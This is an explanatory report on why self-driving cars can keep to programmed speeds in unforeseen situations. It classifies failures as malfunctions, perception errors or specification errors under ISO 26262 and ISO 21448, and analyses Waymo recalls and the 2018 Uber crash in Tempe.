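# Safety failures of self-driving cars that keep to programmed speeds in unanticipated situations

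## How a self-driving car chooses its speed

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove into it at reduced speed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The water swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It filed the recall report with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and the report mentions no broken part.

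A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake in traffic. It can cause harm even when every component works as built, because the software may set an unsafe speed in a situation that its developers did not foresee or its sensors did not detect. How this happens depends on what determines the speed and whether a person is assigned to watch the road.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that supplies the usual vocabulary, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises it at all times and does the rest of the driving. This is driver assistance, although SAE calls it "partial driving automation" and uses "driver assistance"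 only for Level 1. From Level 3 upward, the system does the whole driving task, including watching the road and reacting to it, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 ADS still needs a person who can take over on request, while a Level 4 ADS does not, as long as it stays within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and other conditions for which its developer designed it.

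An automation level describes how driving tasks are divided between the person and the system, not how well the system drives. Waymo's system is at Level 4, as Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* explains. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance despite its name, and *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, states, "You are driving Model S at all times."

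### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a car is driving at 30 mph on a city street while a pedestrian walks toward a crosswalk ahead. Data from its cameras pass through five stages before the car starts to brake.

A self-driving car first senses its surroundings. Waymo's cars do this with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras are used to read signs and lights, and radar measures the speed of moving objects and works through rain or fog. The sensors output raw measurements: images, points in space and velocities.

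Perception software turns the measurements into a description of the scene. Commercial developers publish little about the format of this description, so the clearest account comes from Autoware, an open-source driving platform. In Autoware's *Planning component design*, the perception software outputs a list of detected objects such as pedestrians and vehicles, a cruder set of obstacle positions, the state of each traffic light, and an occupancy grid, which is a map of the surroundings that also marks areas hidden from the sensors. Separate software supplies the car's position and motion, and a stored map supplies the lanes and their traffic rules.

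Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. For the pedestrian, it gives a likely path over the next few seconds and where that path would cross the car's.

Planning combines all of this into a trajectory, a path with a speed attached to every point. Autoware's trajectories usually cover 10 seconds, with a point every 0.1 seconds that has a position, a velocity and an acceleration. If the pedestrian is about to cross, the speeds along the trajectory fall to zero before the crosswalk. Control, the last stage, works the steering, motor and brakes so that the car follows the trajectory.

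The whole sequence then starts again with fresh data. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes decisions made on board in milliseconds and two computers, either of which can take over if the other has a fault. This backup protects against hardware faults but not against a bad rule that both computers run.

Each stage relies on the output of the stage before it. If perception misses a pedestrian, planning will not brake for them, however good its rules are. Autoware has one bypass for this case. Its automatic emergency braking works directly from the cruder point data, and its developers require it to function even when perception fails.

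### Where the target speed comes from

The target speed is the speed the software tries to reach when nothing requires the car to go slower. The simplest source is the speed limit stored in the map. Autoware.Auto's *Behavior planner node*, from an earlier project under the Autoware name, requires the car to follow a mapped lane and stay within its speed limit. Current Autoware adds a maximum speed for the vehicle, which an operator's software can set from outside Autoware.

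Waymo has kept close to the posted limit. Waymo (2023) described its system as one that follows applicable speed limits, and Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed* gives the company's exceptions: slower in construction areas, slightly faster for a lane change, for example. The same article describes videos of Tesla's robotaxis running five or more miles per hour over the limit, so the target is plainly something a company decides. Traffic enters as well. When Waymo opened freeway rides in November 2025, a spokeswoman told Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, that the cars would stay at or below 65 mph while "following the flow of traffic", and might sometimes reach 68. (Waymo later had to pause highway operations, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*.)

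In driver assistance systems, the driver helps set the target speed. Older versions of Tesla's system let the driver choose it fairly directly. One edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a "Max Speed Offset", a percentage by which the car may exceed the detected limit to keep up with traffic. In newer versions the driver instead picks one of five driving profiles, from Sloth, which keeps within the speed limit, to Mad Max. The software works out the speed from the profile, navigation data, past data from other Teslas, the speed of surrounding vehicles and the posted limit. The manual gives no order of precedence among these inputs. The release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* state that a more assertive profile means a higher maximum speed, and that the driver remains responsible for the car's speed. Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers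 set their own speed*, which reports a test of the change, objects that it took away a safety feature. The objection is reasonable, because drivers are responsible for a speed that they can no longer cap with a number, although they can still brake.

### How hazards lower the speed

Starting from the target speed, the planner looks for reasons to go slower. In Autoware's standard planner each reason has its own module, and a developer can switch modules on or off. A selection:

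| Reason to slow down | What the software needs | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Object on the path | A detected object | Yes |
| Slower vehicle ahead | A detected object | Yes |
| Person moving toward the path | A detected object | Yes |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | A detected object, and the crosswalk on the map | Yes |
| Sharp curve | Only the planned path | Yes |
| Building or large vehicle that may hide a person | The occupancy grid or detected objects | No |
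| Speed bump | The bump on the map | No |
| Lane outside the ODD | A tag on the map | No |

A car travelling at speed *v* around a bend of radius *r* has a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. If the software caps that acceleration at *a*, the highest speed it allows is √(*a* × *r*). With an illustrative cap of 2 m/s² and a radius of 50 metres, that speed is 10 m/s, or about 22 mph, even if the posted limit is higher.

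Leaving aside the smoothing that keeps the ride comfortable, the planned speed at a point *s* along the path is roughly

*v*(*s*) = min { *v*<sub>target</sub>, *v*<sub>1</sub>(*s*), *v*<sub>2</sub>(*s*), … , *v*<sub>n</sub>(*s*) }

where each numbered term is a limit from a module that has found a reason to slow down. An obstacle on the path contributes a limit of zero just in front of it.

### No reason to slow means permission to drive at the target speed

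If no module detects a reason to slow down, the numbered terms drop out and the formula leaves the target speed unchanged. The formula does not require positive evidence that the road is clear.

Autoware's interfaces follow this pattern. In Autoware's *Obstacle Cruise Planner*, an older module for following other vehicles, the software sends out a speed limit while the car follows a vehicle. A separate command clears the limit and lets the car speed up again. The software's record of its reasons is similar. According to Autoware's *Planning factors*, the default implementation reports only reasons for stopping or slowing. A car at its target speed therefore reports no reason, whether the road is empty or its perception has missed a person.

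A missing limit can thus have quite different causes. The road may really be clear. Perception may have failed to deliver the hazard. Or perception delivered it and no rule covered it, or the developer had switched the relevant module off. (The car in San Antonio had slowed, so it did have a reason; the resulting speed was simply above zero where it should have been zero.)

A developer can program a car to slow down where its view is blocked. Autoware's module for hidden areas uses the occupancy grid to reduce speed where a building or a large vehicle could conceal somebody. The module is off by default, so a car can work exactly as designed and still lack this reason to slow down. We can infer little about any commercial fleet from that setting, because Autoware's developers present Autoware as a platform for others to extend. They state that providing complete functions is not one of its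 goals, so each user has to decide which modules the local roads require.

### Programmed speed when the planner is learned

The modules above are rules that people wrote. Newer planners learn much of their behaviour from data, so the term "programmed speed" may not apply to them.

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes the company's current design, in which one large model feeds the driving software. A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features. A slower component, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car. Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), also list the car's own recent history as an input. Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce the large one, and these smaller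 models run in the vehicle.

In such a design, the model learns from training how fast to pass a parked van, and no engineer specifies the speed. Waymo trains the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which it drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for the results. A second model, the Critic, flags poor driving from real trips, and Waymo generates better alternatives as further training data.

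Some speed rules remain explicit. Waymo still uses detailed maps, but now as one more input alongside the sensors. A separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws and can block one that breaks them. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* therefore calls Waymo's system a hybrid. Autoware similarly lets users replace its rule-based planner with the learned Diffusion Planner while the route planning and the final validator keep running.

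It is hard to judge from outside how much protection the validation layer gives. Waymo calls the layer independent but does not publish its constraints in these posts. According to the 2025 post, the main model also produces signals for trajectory validation, and its explicit list of objects and road features makes validation possible. If the layer relies on that list, both the planner and the layer could miss a hazard that the list omits. A check against physics and traffic law will also pass a trajectory that is lawful and drivable but far too fast for the circumstances, unless someone has written a constraint to cover them.

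The slower component, a vision-language model, is meant for such situations. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear, where the fire is a reason to change route even though the road geometry is not. But the company acknowledges that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, so the driving software receives their output as a hint, while the faster component sets the speed from moment to moment.

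A learned planner's speed is "programmed" in a looser sense. The developer determines how the car will drive by choosing the training data, the rewards and the hard limits, then releases a fixed version after its own safety review. The released system produces the speed by working as built, even though nobody entered that speed directly. The model will still produce a speed in a situation that neither the training nor the limits covered.

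### The edges of the system: ODD, remote assistance and stopping

A developer can also deal with a hazard by keeping the car away from it. SAE International's definition of the operational design domain (ODD) covers environment, geography, time of day and road features. One of its examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The ODD also affects speed indirectly by limiting which roads the car can use, and therefore which target speeds. A Waymo engineer told Baron in 2025 that in heavy rain a car might take surface streets instead of freeways. After the flood in San Antonio, Waymo narrowed its ODD the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding.

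Conditions can change during a trip, however, and SAE leaves the ADS to decide when a change, such as worsening weather or obscured lane lines, is serious enough to require a response. The boundary therefore protects the car only where the car can recognise it or the operator has marked it on the map in advance.

When an ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, it can request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice while the ADS continues to do all the driving. In SAE's example, a car stops for an object that appears too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers and brakes in real time. Waymo (2023) wrote that its cars resolved the vast majority of their stops without assistance, though this is the company's own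 description of an earlier system. As SAE defines it, remote assistance begins only after the car registers an event, and does not include continuous monitoring of the car.

If the trip cannot or should not continue, the car needs to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. With driver assistance, the human must do this. A Level 4 ADS must be able to do it alone when a failure prevents it from driving reliably or when it leaves its ODD. Depending on the circumstances, it may stop in its lane, pull over to the shoulder or drive back to a depot. If the car has no fault and its software determines that it is inside its ODD on a clear road, it continues at its target speed.

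## Specification error, perception error and malfunction

A car may hold its target speed toward a hazard because it has a fault, because it has misperceived the road, or because it is following a rule that does not fit the situation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers these causes in two standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers systems that are dangerous even when they work as built.

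ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent" (quoted in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). The failure may be random, such as a flipped bit in a memory chip, or systematic, such as a software bug that every copy shares. Koopman and Widen point out that this approach implicitly treats a system as safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly.

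According to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the older standard assumes that a system's intended functionality is safe. ISO 21448 fills that gap by addressing the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built. It applies to automation levels 1 to 5, so it covers driver assistance as well as ADSs. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025, so the wording below may change.

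### The definitions in ISO 21448

ISO defines a functional insufficiency as an "insufficiency of specification or performance insufficiency", and then defines each half.

- An insufficiency of specification is a "specification, possibly incomplete, contributing to either a hazardous behaviour" or to an "inability to prevent or detect and mitigate a reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse". It has this effect "when activated by one or more triggering conditions".
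- A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to either of the same outcomes, again when a triggering condition activates it.
- A triggering condition is a "specific condition of a scenario" that "serves as an initiator for a subsequent system reaction", where that reaction contributes to one of the two outcomes.

The wording on misuse matters mostly for driver assistance. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep while a Level 2 system drives on a highway. The driver can then no longer correct the system's mistake, though falling asleep did not cause it.

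ISO applies these terms both to the whole vehicle and to its elements, which are parts of the system such as an object detector or a planner. When a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency at vehicle level, the vehicle behaves hazardously, for example by braking too little. At element level, the result is an output insufficiency, such as an object missing from the detector's list, which contributes to hazardous behaviour either alone or together with wrong outputs from other elements. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives examples. Specifying too little braking for some scenario is an insufficiency of specification at vehicle level, and choosing a detection range too short for the ODD is one at element level. A detector that finds too few of the obstacles in front of it has a performance insufficiency at element level.

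A specification error means that the required behaviour is missing, incomplete or wrongly ranked for the situation. A perception error means that the system's picture of its surroundings is wrong or incomplete. Performance can also fall short in areas other than perception. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) lists limited computing power and limited steering capability alongside limited radar range.

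### One obstacle, four causes

Suppose a car is driving at 40 mph on a country road at dusk, and a cow is standing in its lane 50 metres ahead. Braking at 6 m/s² would stop the car in about 27 metres, ignoring the short delay before the brakes act. In each row of this example, the car hits the cow anyway.

| Cause | What happens | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The planner requests 6 m/s², but a bug in the brake controller delivers only 2 m/s² | About 24 mph |
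| Insufficiency of specification, vehicle level | The software detects the cow, but its rule for animals is to slow to 10 mph and let them move away. The cow stays where it is | 10 mph |
| Insufficiency of specification, element level | The developers required the detector to find animals from 20 metres. It does so, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² from there | About 20 mph |
| Performance insufficiency, element level | The detector usually finds cows from 60 metres, but not a brown cow against a dark hedge | 40 mph |

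The triggering condition in the second row is a cow that does not move. In the last row, it is the combination of dusk, a hedge and a brown coat.

How long a perception error lasts also matters. The car in the example has about 23 metres to spare, which it covers in 1.3 seconds. If the detector misses the cow for one second, the car still stops in time. If it misses the cow for two seconds, the car hits it at about 27 mph. Czarnecki and Kuwajima analyse patterns of errors over time because later, harder braking can make up for a brief miss but not for a persistent one.

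The boundary between malfunction and performance insufficiency is less clear than the existence of two standards suggests. If the developers had specified that the detector must find every cow, missing one would also violate the specification. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but it separates the two because they call for different measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this separation because developers have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent. It also found no way to validate a safety concept under ISO 26262 when the sensors are noisy.

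Some evidence suggests that functional insufficiencies are more common than faults. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, classified more than 2,500 disengagements (occasions when automated driving ended during road tests) from California's reports for 2021. They attributed five times as many to insufficiencies as to faults. The ratio is rough because the researchers made the classifications themselves, from company descriptions that were often ambiguous.

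### The repair test

Developers can inspect their own system to find an insufficiency. Outsiders usually have only a crash investigation or a recall filing, so they can more easily judge whether correcting perception alone, or the rule alone, would have prevented the harm. This repair test was devised for this report and is not part of either standard.

To apply it, imagine the crash again with perception corrected and the rule unchanged, and then with the rule corrected and perception unchanged.

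| | Rule corrected, perception unchanged: no harm | Rule corrected, perception unchanged: harm remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception corrected, rule unchanged: no harm** | Either repair suffices | Only the perception repair helps |
| **Perception corrected, rule unchanged: harm remains** | Only the rule repair helps | Both repairs are needed |

The crash came from a perception error if only the perception repair helps, and from a specification error if only the rule repair helps. The bottom-right result holds only if the two repairs together would prevent the harm. Otherwise, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in a malfunction or in another driver's behaviour that no car could have avoided.

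*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) gives the example of a truck carrying plates of ice on its roof. The car behind it cannot sense the load well, so it does not increase its distance, and its specified evasive manoeuvre is inadequate when the ice falls. Either better sensing, which could have led to a longer gap, or a better manoeuvre might have been enough to avoid the ice. The example also shows that hazardous behaviour can be an omission, such as not adjusting speed or distance.

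When a crash needs two insufficiencies at once, removing either one prevents it. ISO calls these multiple-point functional insufficiencies. When each insufficiency could cause the crash by itself, the developer has to remove both. Suppose the detector misses the cow, and the rule for a detected cow would only have slowed the car to 10 mph. Better perception alone would reduce the speed at impact but not prevent the collision. (The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 involved errors of both kinds.)

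The test is trivial unless the repairs are limited, because a rule that held every car to 5 mph would prevent most crashes, and so would perception that could detect objects behind hedges. A fair repair to the rule uses only information the software had and still lets the car make ordinary trips, while one to perception adds only what sensors available at the time could have measured.

Even with these limits, the result can depend on which rules an analyst accepts as reasonable. If the analyst accepts a rule that a car should slow down whenever dusk shortens the distance at which it can detect a cow, a rule repair would also have helped in the last row of the cow example, and that crash moves from "only the perception repair helps" to "either repair suffices". Anyone who applies the test should therefore specify which repair they mean.

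### Prediction errors and the towed pickup

After detecting a road user, the software predicts where that road user will go, then chooses a speed. Fu and colleagues describe a test car turning right at a T-junction. The perception software correctly detected and tracked a pedestrian, but the system did not predict that they would cross. The car did not slow down, and the human driver took over.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain why a prediction error is hard to classify. An engineer can check perception against ground truth, the actual state of the world at that moment. Prediction has no such ground truth, because several futures are possible at the time of the prediction. A prediction should reflect the range of plausible futures, and leaving out a likely one is an error. This resembles a perception error because the car's model of the world is wrong, and a specification error because somebody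 had to decide, directly or through training data, which futures the software should allow for.

Waymo's recall of February 2024 falls into this middle ground. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, while the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on its right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody, and neither car was carrying riders.

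Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. The recall report adds that the pickup's rearmost axle had a significant steering angle, so the pickup did not follow in line behind the tow truck. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line, or move in the direction it was facing, and so clear the lane, but Waymo has confirmed neither. Waymo did not give a cause in the recall report's field for it, and neither document describes what the software update changed. Waymo had installed the update on all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

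Two collisions within minutes make a random hardware fault very unlikely. Both cars ran the same software, encountered the same unusual arrangement and made the same mistake. A software bug remains possible, since it would also affect both cars.

Neither document mentions a failure to detect the pickup. If detection worked, more accurate data on the pickup's position at that moment would not have prevented either collision, but a correct prediction of its path would have prevented both. A rule might also have prevented them, such as one that kept the car out of any space a vehicle currently occupies, regardless of that vehicle's predicted path. Such a rule would be awkward in dense traffic, where a car constantly moves into space that the vehicle ahead is about to leave. For crashes like these, the repair test needs a separate trial that corrects only the prediction.

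Koopman and Widen describe a comparable crash, in which a robotaxi was following an articulated bus. Its software detected both halves of the bus, but the tracking system ignored the rear half in favour of the front half, and the car ran into the rear. This was a perception error because the software was already wrong about what was in front of the car, although in both cases the difficulty came from two joined bodies that did not move as one.

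### Categories the software never had

One objection to the distinction between specification and perception errors is that a missing category can count as either. Suppose cones close a lane, and the software has no category for a closed lane. It detects each cone, finds a gap wide enough for the car, and drives through at its target speed. Engineers can call this a perception error, because the software's model of the road omitted the closure, or a specification error, because nobody had required the software to recognise closures.

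ISO's examples are consistent with both readings. A system has an insufficiency of specification if it cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the sign was never in its specification. An emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle has a performance insufficiency. Both systems mishandle a sign, but they differ in what the developers had required them to do.

When a self-driving car fails to recognise a closed lane, the type of error depends on whether the developers listed "closed lane" among the things to recognise. If they did, the error lies in perception. If they didn't, it lies in the specification, even though it shows up as a gap in what the car perceives.

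This reply works for a developer with access to the requirements, but it does not help an outsider much. Fu and colleagues faced this problem when they studied driving systems as black boxes. They classified the systems' wrong outputs because finding root causes requires detailed information about the internal hardware and software. The objection also shows that the two repairs can depend on each other. A new "closed lane" category in perception and a rule that uses it have no effect without each other. Both are needed unless a cruder rule, such as not driving between cones that span the lane, would work with the existing categories.

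### Requirements on perception are specifications too

The next objection questions whether perception and specification are separate at all. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) describes how developers derive safety requirements for perception. They start with a hazard analysis of the situations the car may meet in its ODD, then decide what kinds of facts the software has to perceive and how much uncertainty about each is acceptable in each situation. For pedestrians, the requirements would cover position, size, movement and activity, along with the range and timing of detection, and each of these requirements is a specification that can be wrong.

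*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites an example of deriving a perception requirement from a behaviour requirement. Because a car must stop for a pedestrian using a crossing, its detector must locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. If that figure should have been 20 cm, a detector that is wrong by 40 cm meets its requirement, but the car stops too late. ISO counts this as an insufficiency of specification, a term that explicitly includes flaws in such derived requirements.

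A perception error can, however, be defined without reference to what the system was required to do. Salay and colleagues define a perception task as a function *T* that gives the correct output *T*(*x*) for each sensor input *x*. A component *C* that carries out the task misperceives whenever its output *C*(*x*) ≠ *T*(*x*). By this definition, the 40 cm error is a misperception even though the detector passed its tests. Many misperceptions are harmless, such as missing a car far away, so they then look for the patterns of misperception that would lead to a crash in a given scenario.

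A flawed specification can be the source of a perception error. The pedestrian example and the cow that the detector found only from 20 metres are both perception errors under the repair test, since better perception would have prevented the harm. At element level, ISO would classify both as insufficiencies of specification. "Perception error" describes what the software got wrong, while ISO's term describes where in development the mistake arose. Attributing a crash to a "specification error" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether the flawed requirement concerned the car's behaviour or its perception. In the remaining cases here, the term refers to behaviour.

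Czarnecki and Salay also point out that the mathematical definition assumes people agree on the correct output of the function *T*. They use the term "conceptual uncertainty" for cases where people interpret the same concept differently, and they suggest measuring it by how often human labellers disagree. For example, if labellers disagree about whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, there is no single correct answer against which to judge the detector until somebody specifies one.

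### Planners without written rules

A planner that has learned from data how fast to approach a cow may have no written rule that an engineer could identify as wrong.

Engineers can still judge the planner against a driving policy, ISO's term for the "strategy and rules defining acceptable actions" of the vehicle, which applies however the developer implements the planner. Czarnecki and Kuwajima similarly say that planned actions have no ground truth, but that engineers can assess their quality or how far they deviate from a desired policy. For the repair test, correcting the rule then means changing the rewards, training examples or hard limits until the planner chooses an acceptable speed from the same perception output.

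The reply has two weaknesses. If the developers never stated what the car should do near a standing cow, nobody can tell whether the planner failed to learn a required behaviour (a performance insufficiency) or nobody required it (an insufficiency of specification). Retraining is also less precise than editing a rule, because it may change the car's behaviour in other situations, so the imagined replay may differ from the crash in more than one respect.

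The distinction is weakest when a single network turns sensor data directly into a trajectory without producing a separate list of objects, because an analyst then has no intermediate output to correct. Waymo's design still outputs objects and road features, so an analyst could in principle apply the repair test, but only with access to the car's logs.

### Choosing a remedy

Classifying a failure as a specification error, a perception error or a malfunction helps identify the remedy. Malfunctions call for measures such as error-correcting memory, monitoring circuits that detect a frozen program, and backup computers.

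Fu and colleagues list remedies for perception errors: more accurate sensors, detailed maps that help with lane detection, and combinations of radar and cameras that miss fewer objects. None of these would help a car that had detected the cow and followed a rule to slow only to 10 mph. That car needs a new rule, or a separate check that blocks unsafe commands from the planner.

Fu and colleagues also tested a remedy that does not require finding the exact error in advance. They ran three different driving systems, Baidu Apollo, Autoware.Auto and comma.ai's openpilot, in the same simulated scenario. The results suggested that a car could avoid some errors by switching control to another system at the right moment, even a less advanced one. The simulation was open-loop, meaning the systems' plans did not affect the car's motion, so it did not show that switching would work on the road.

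Specification errors may be harder to look for systematically. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for identifying insufficiencies of specification, which can arise because developers do not know how the car will need to behave on the road. According to Koopman and Widen, a related weakness of the SOTIF process is that it presumes developers can write a sufficiently complete specification before they deploy the car.

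A narrower ODD can prevent failures from either kind of error by keeping the car away from the triggering condition. Barring cars from roads through cattle pasture after sunset, for example, would work whether the detector or the rule was at fault. But the restriction makes the service less useful, and it requires the operator to know where and when the triggering condition will occur. Some conditions, such as a badly towed pickup, can occur on any street.

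## Two crashes with both kinds of error: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with an ADS it was still developing, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's recordings to reconstruct what the software did beforehand.

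A malfunction is an unlikely explanation. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no defect in any major mechanical system.

### The last ten seconds in Tempe

The speed limit on this stretch was 45 mph, also the highest speed at which Uber tested in Tempe. About ten seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 35 mph and began to accelerate because the limit had gone up. It was night, but streetlights lit the road. Herzberg was crossing from the median, on the car's left, toward the car's lane on the right. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on.

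| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between moving along the left lane and stationary |
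| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
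| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had been slowing gradually, but until 0.2 seconds before impact this was only for a right turn at the next junction.

### Why each reclassification erased her path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the object's previously recorded positions and a goal typical of its class. The usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was to continue along that lane. When the classification changed, the software treated the object as new and stopped using the earlier positions. With no record of movement, it generally predicted that the object would stay where it was.

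At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had classified Herzberg as a "vehicle" for long enough to predict some movement. But the goal it assigned to a vehicle was to travel along the left lane, parallel to the car's path, while Herzberg was walking across the road. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other". It treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

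The car could have predicted Herzberg's path from the positions it discarded. She was about 10 feet from the median curb 5.6 seconds before impact, and by 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane. A line through those two points continues into the car's lane.

If the repair test corrects only perception, the software classifies Herzberg as a pedestrian throughout and keeps her earlier positions. According to the NTSB, it might then have predicted from her observed movement that she would cross. If the test corrects only the rule, the classification still changes, but the software keeps her positions. Those positions would probably also have revealed the crossing, although the goals for vehicles and bicycles would still have biased the prediction toward the left lane. Either repair would probably have been enough. The rule is part of the prediction software, so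 this was partly a prediction error, like Waymo's collisions with the towed pickup in Phoenix.

The car had enough time to stop. The ADS could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, Herzberg was more than 42 metres away until about 2.3 seconds before impact. By then, the software had been tracking her for more than three seconds.

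### No provision for crossing away from a crosswalk

The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross the road only from their movement, and only if it continuously classified them as pedestrians.

Uber's staff knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, although the software was not designed to anticipate it. The company trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, partly with motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. On the median beside the crash site, decorative brickwork looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The NTSB considered the software's failure to account for jaywalkers an expected limitation of a system under development, but found that Uber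 should have compensated for it with other safeguards.

If Uber had only added "crossing the road" as a possible goal for pedestrians anywhere, the change would not have applied to Herzberg, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Classifying her correctly might have been enough without the new goal, because the software could have predicted her path from her movement. If that prediction had come too late or been too weak, Uber would have needed both changes.

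This result depends on why the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB gives two explanations. In its reconstruction, it attributes the failure to the lack of a crosswalk and a design that did not consider jaywalkers. In its later analysis, it says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and it attributes the misclassification to the difficulty of identifying objects. If the first explanation is right, the specification error caused the perception error, and correcting the design could also have corrected the classification.

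### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as needing more braking to avoid a collision than the ADS's limits allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, a delay the operator could end by taking over. Uber told investigators it added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator was the main safeguard, yet the software gave no alert when the delay began.

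After one second, the software checked again whether braking within its limits could avoid the collision. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact.

These rules made hard braking unlikely in a real emergency. The delay began only when the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and a second later the car was usually closer to the hazard. It would brake hard only if the danger had eased during that second, for instance because the pedestrian had moved on.

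Removing the delay would not have been enough to prevent the crash. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. The estimates below ignore any lag in the brakes.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| No delay, with Uber's limits unchanged | 30 to 35 mph |
| No delay, with braking allowed to build up four times as fast | Just over 20 mph |

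The last row uses the build-up limit that Uber adopted after the crash and keeps the 7 m/s² cap. The police found that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. If it had braked that hard instantly, it would have stopped just short of her, but brakes take a moment to act.

A better braking rule alone would thus have made the collision less severe, but only a very aggressive one could have prevented it. With better perception, the car would have slowed earlier and avoided the emergency.

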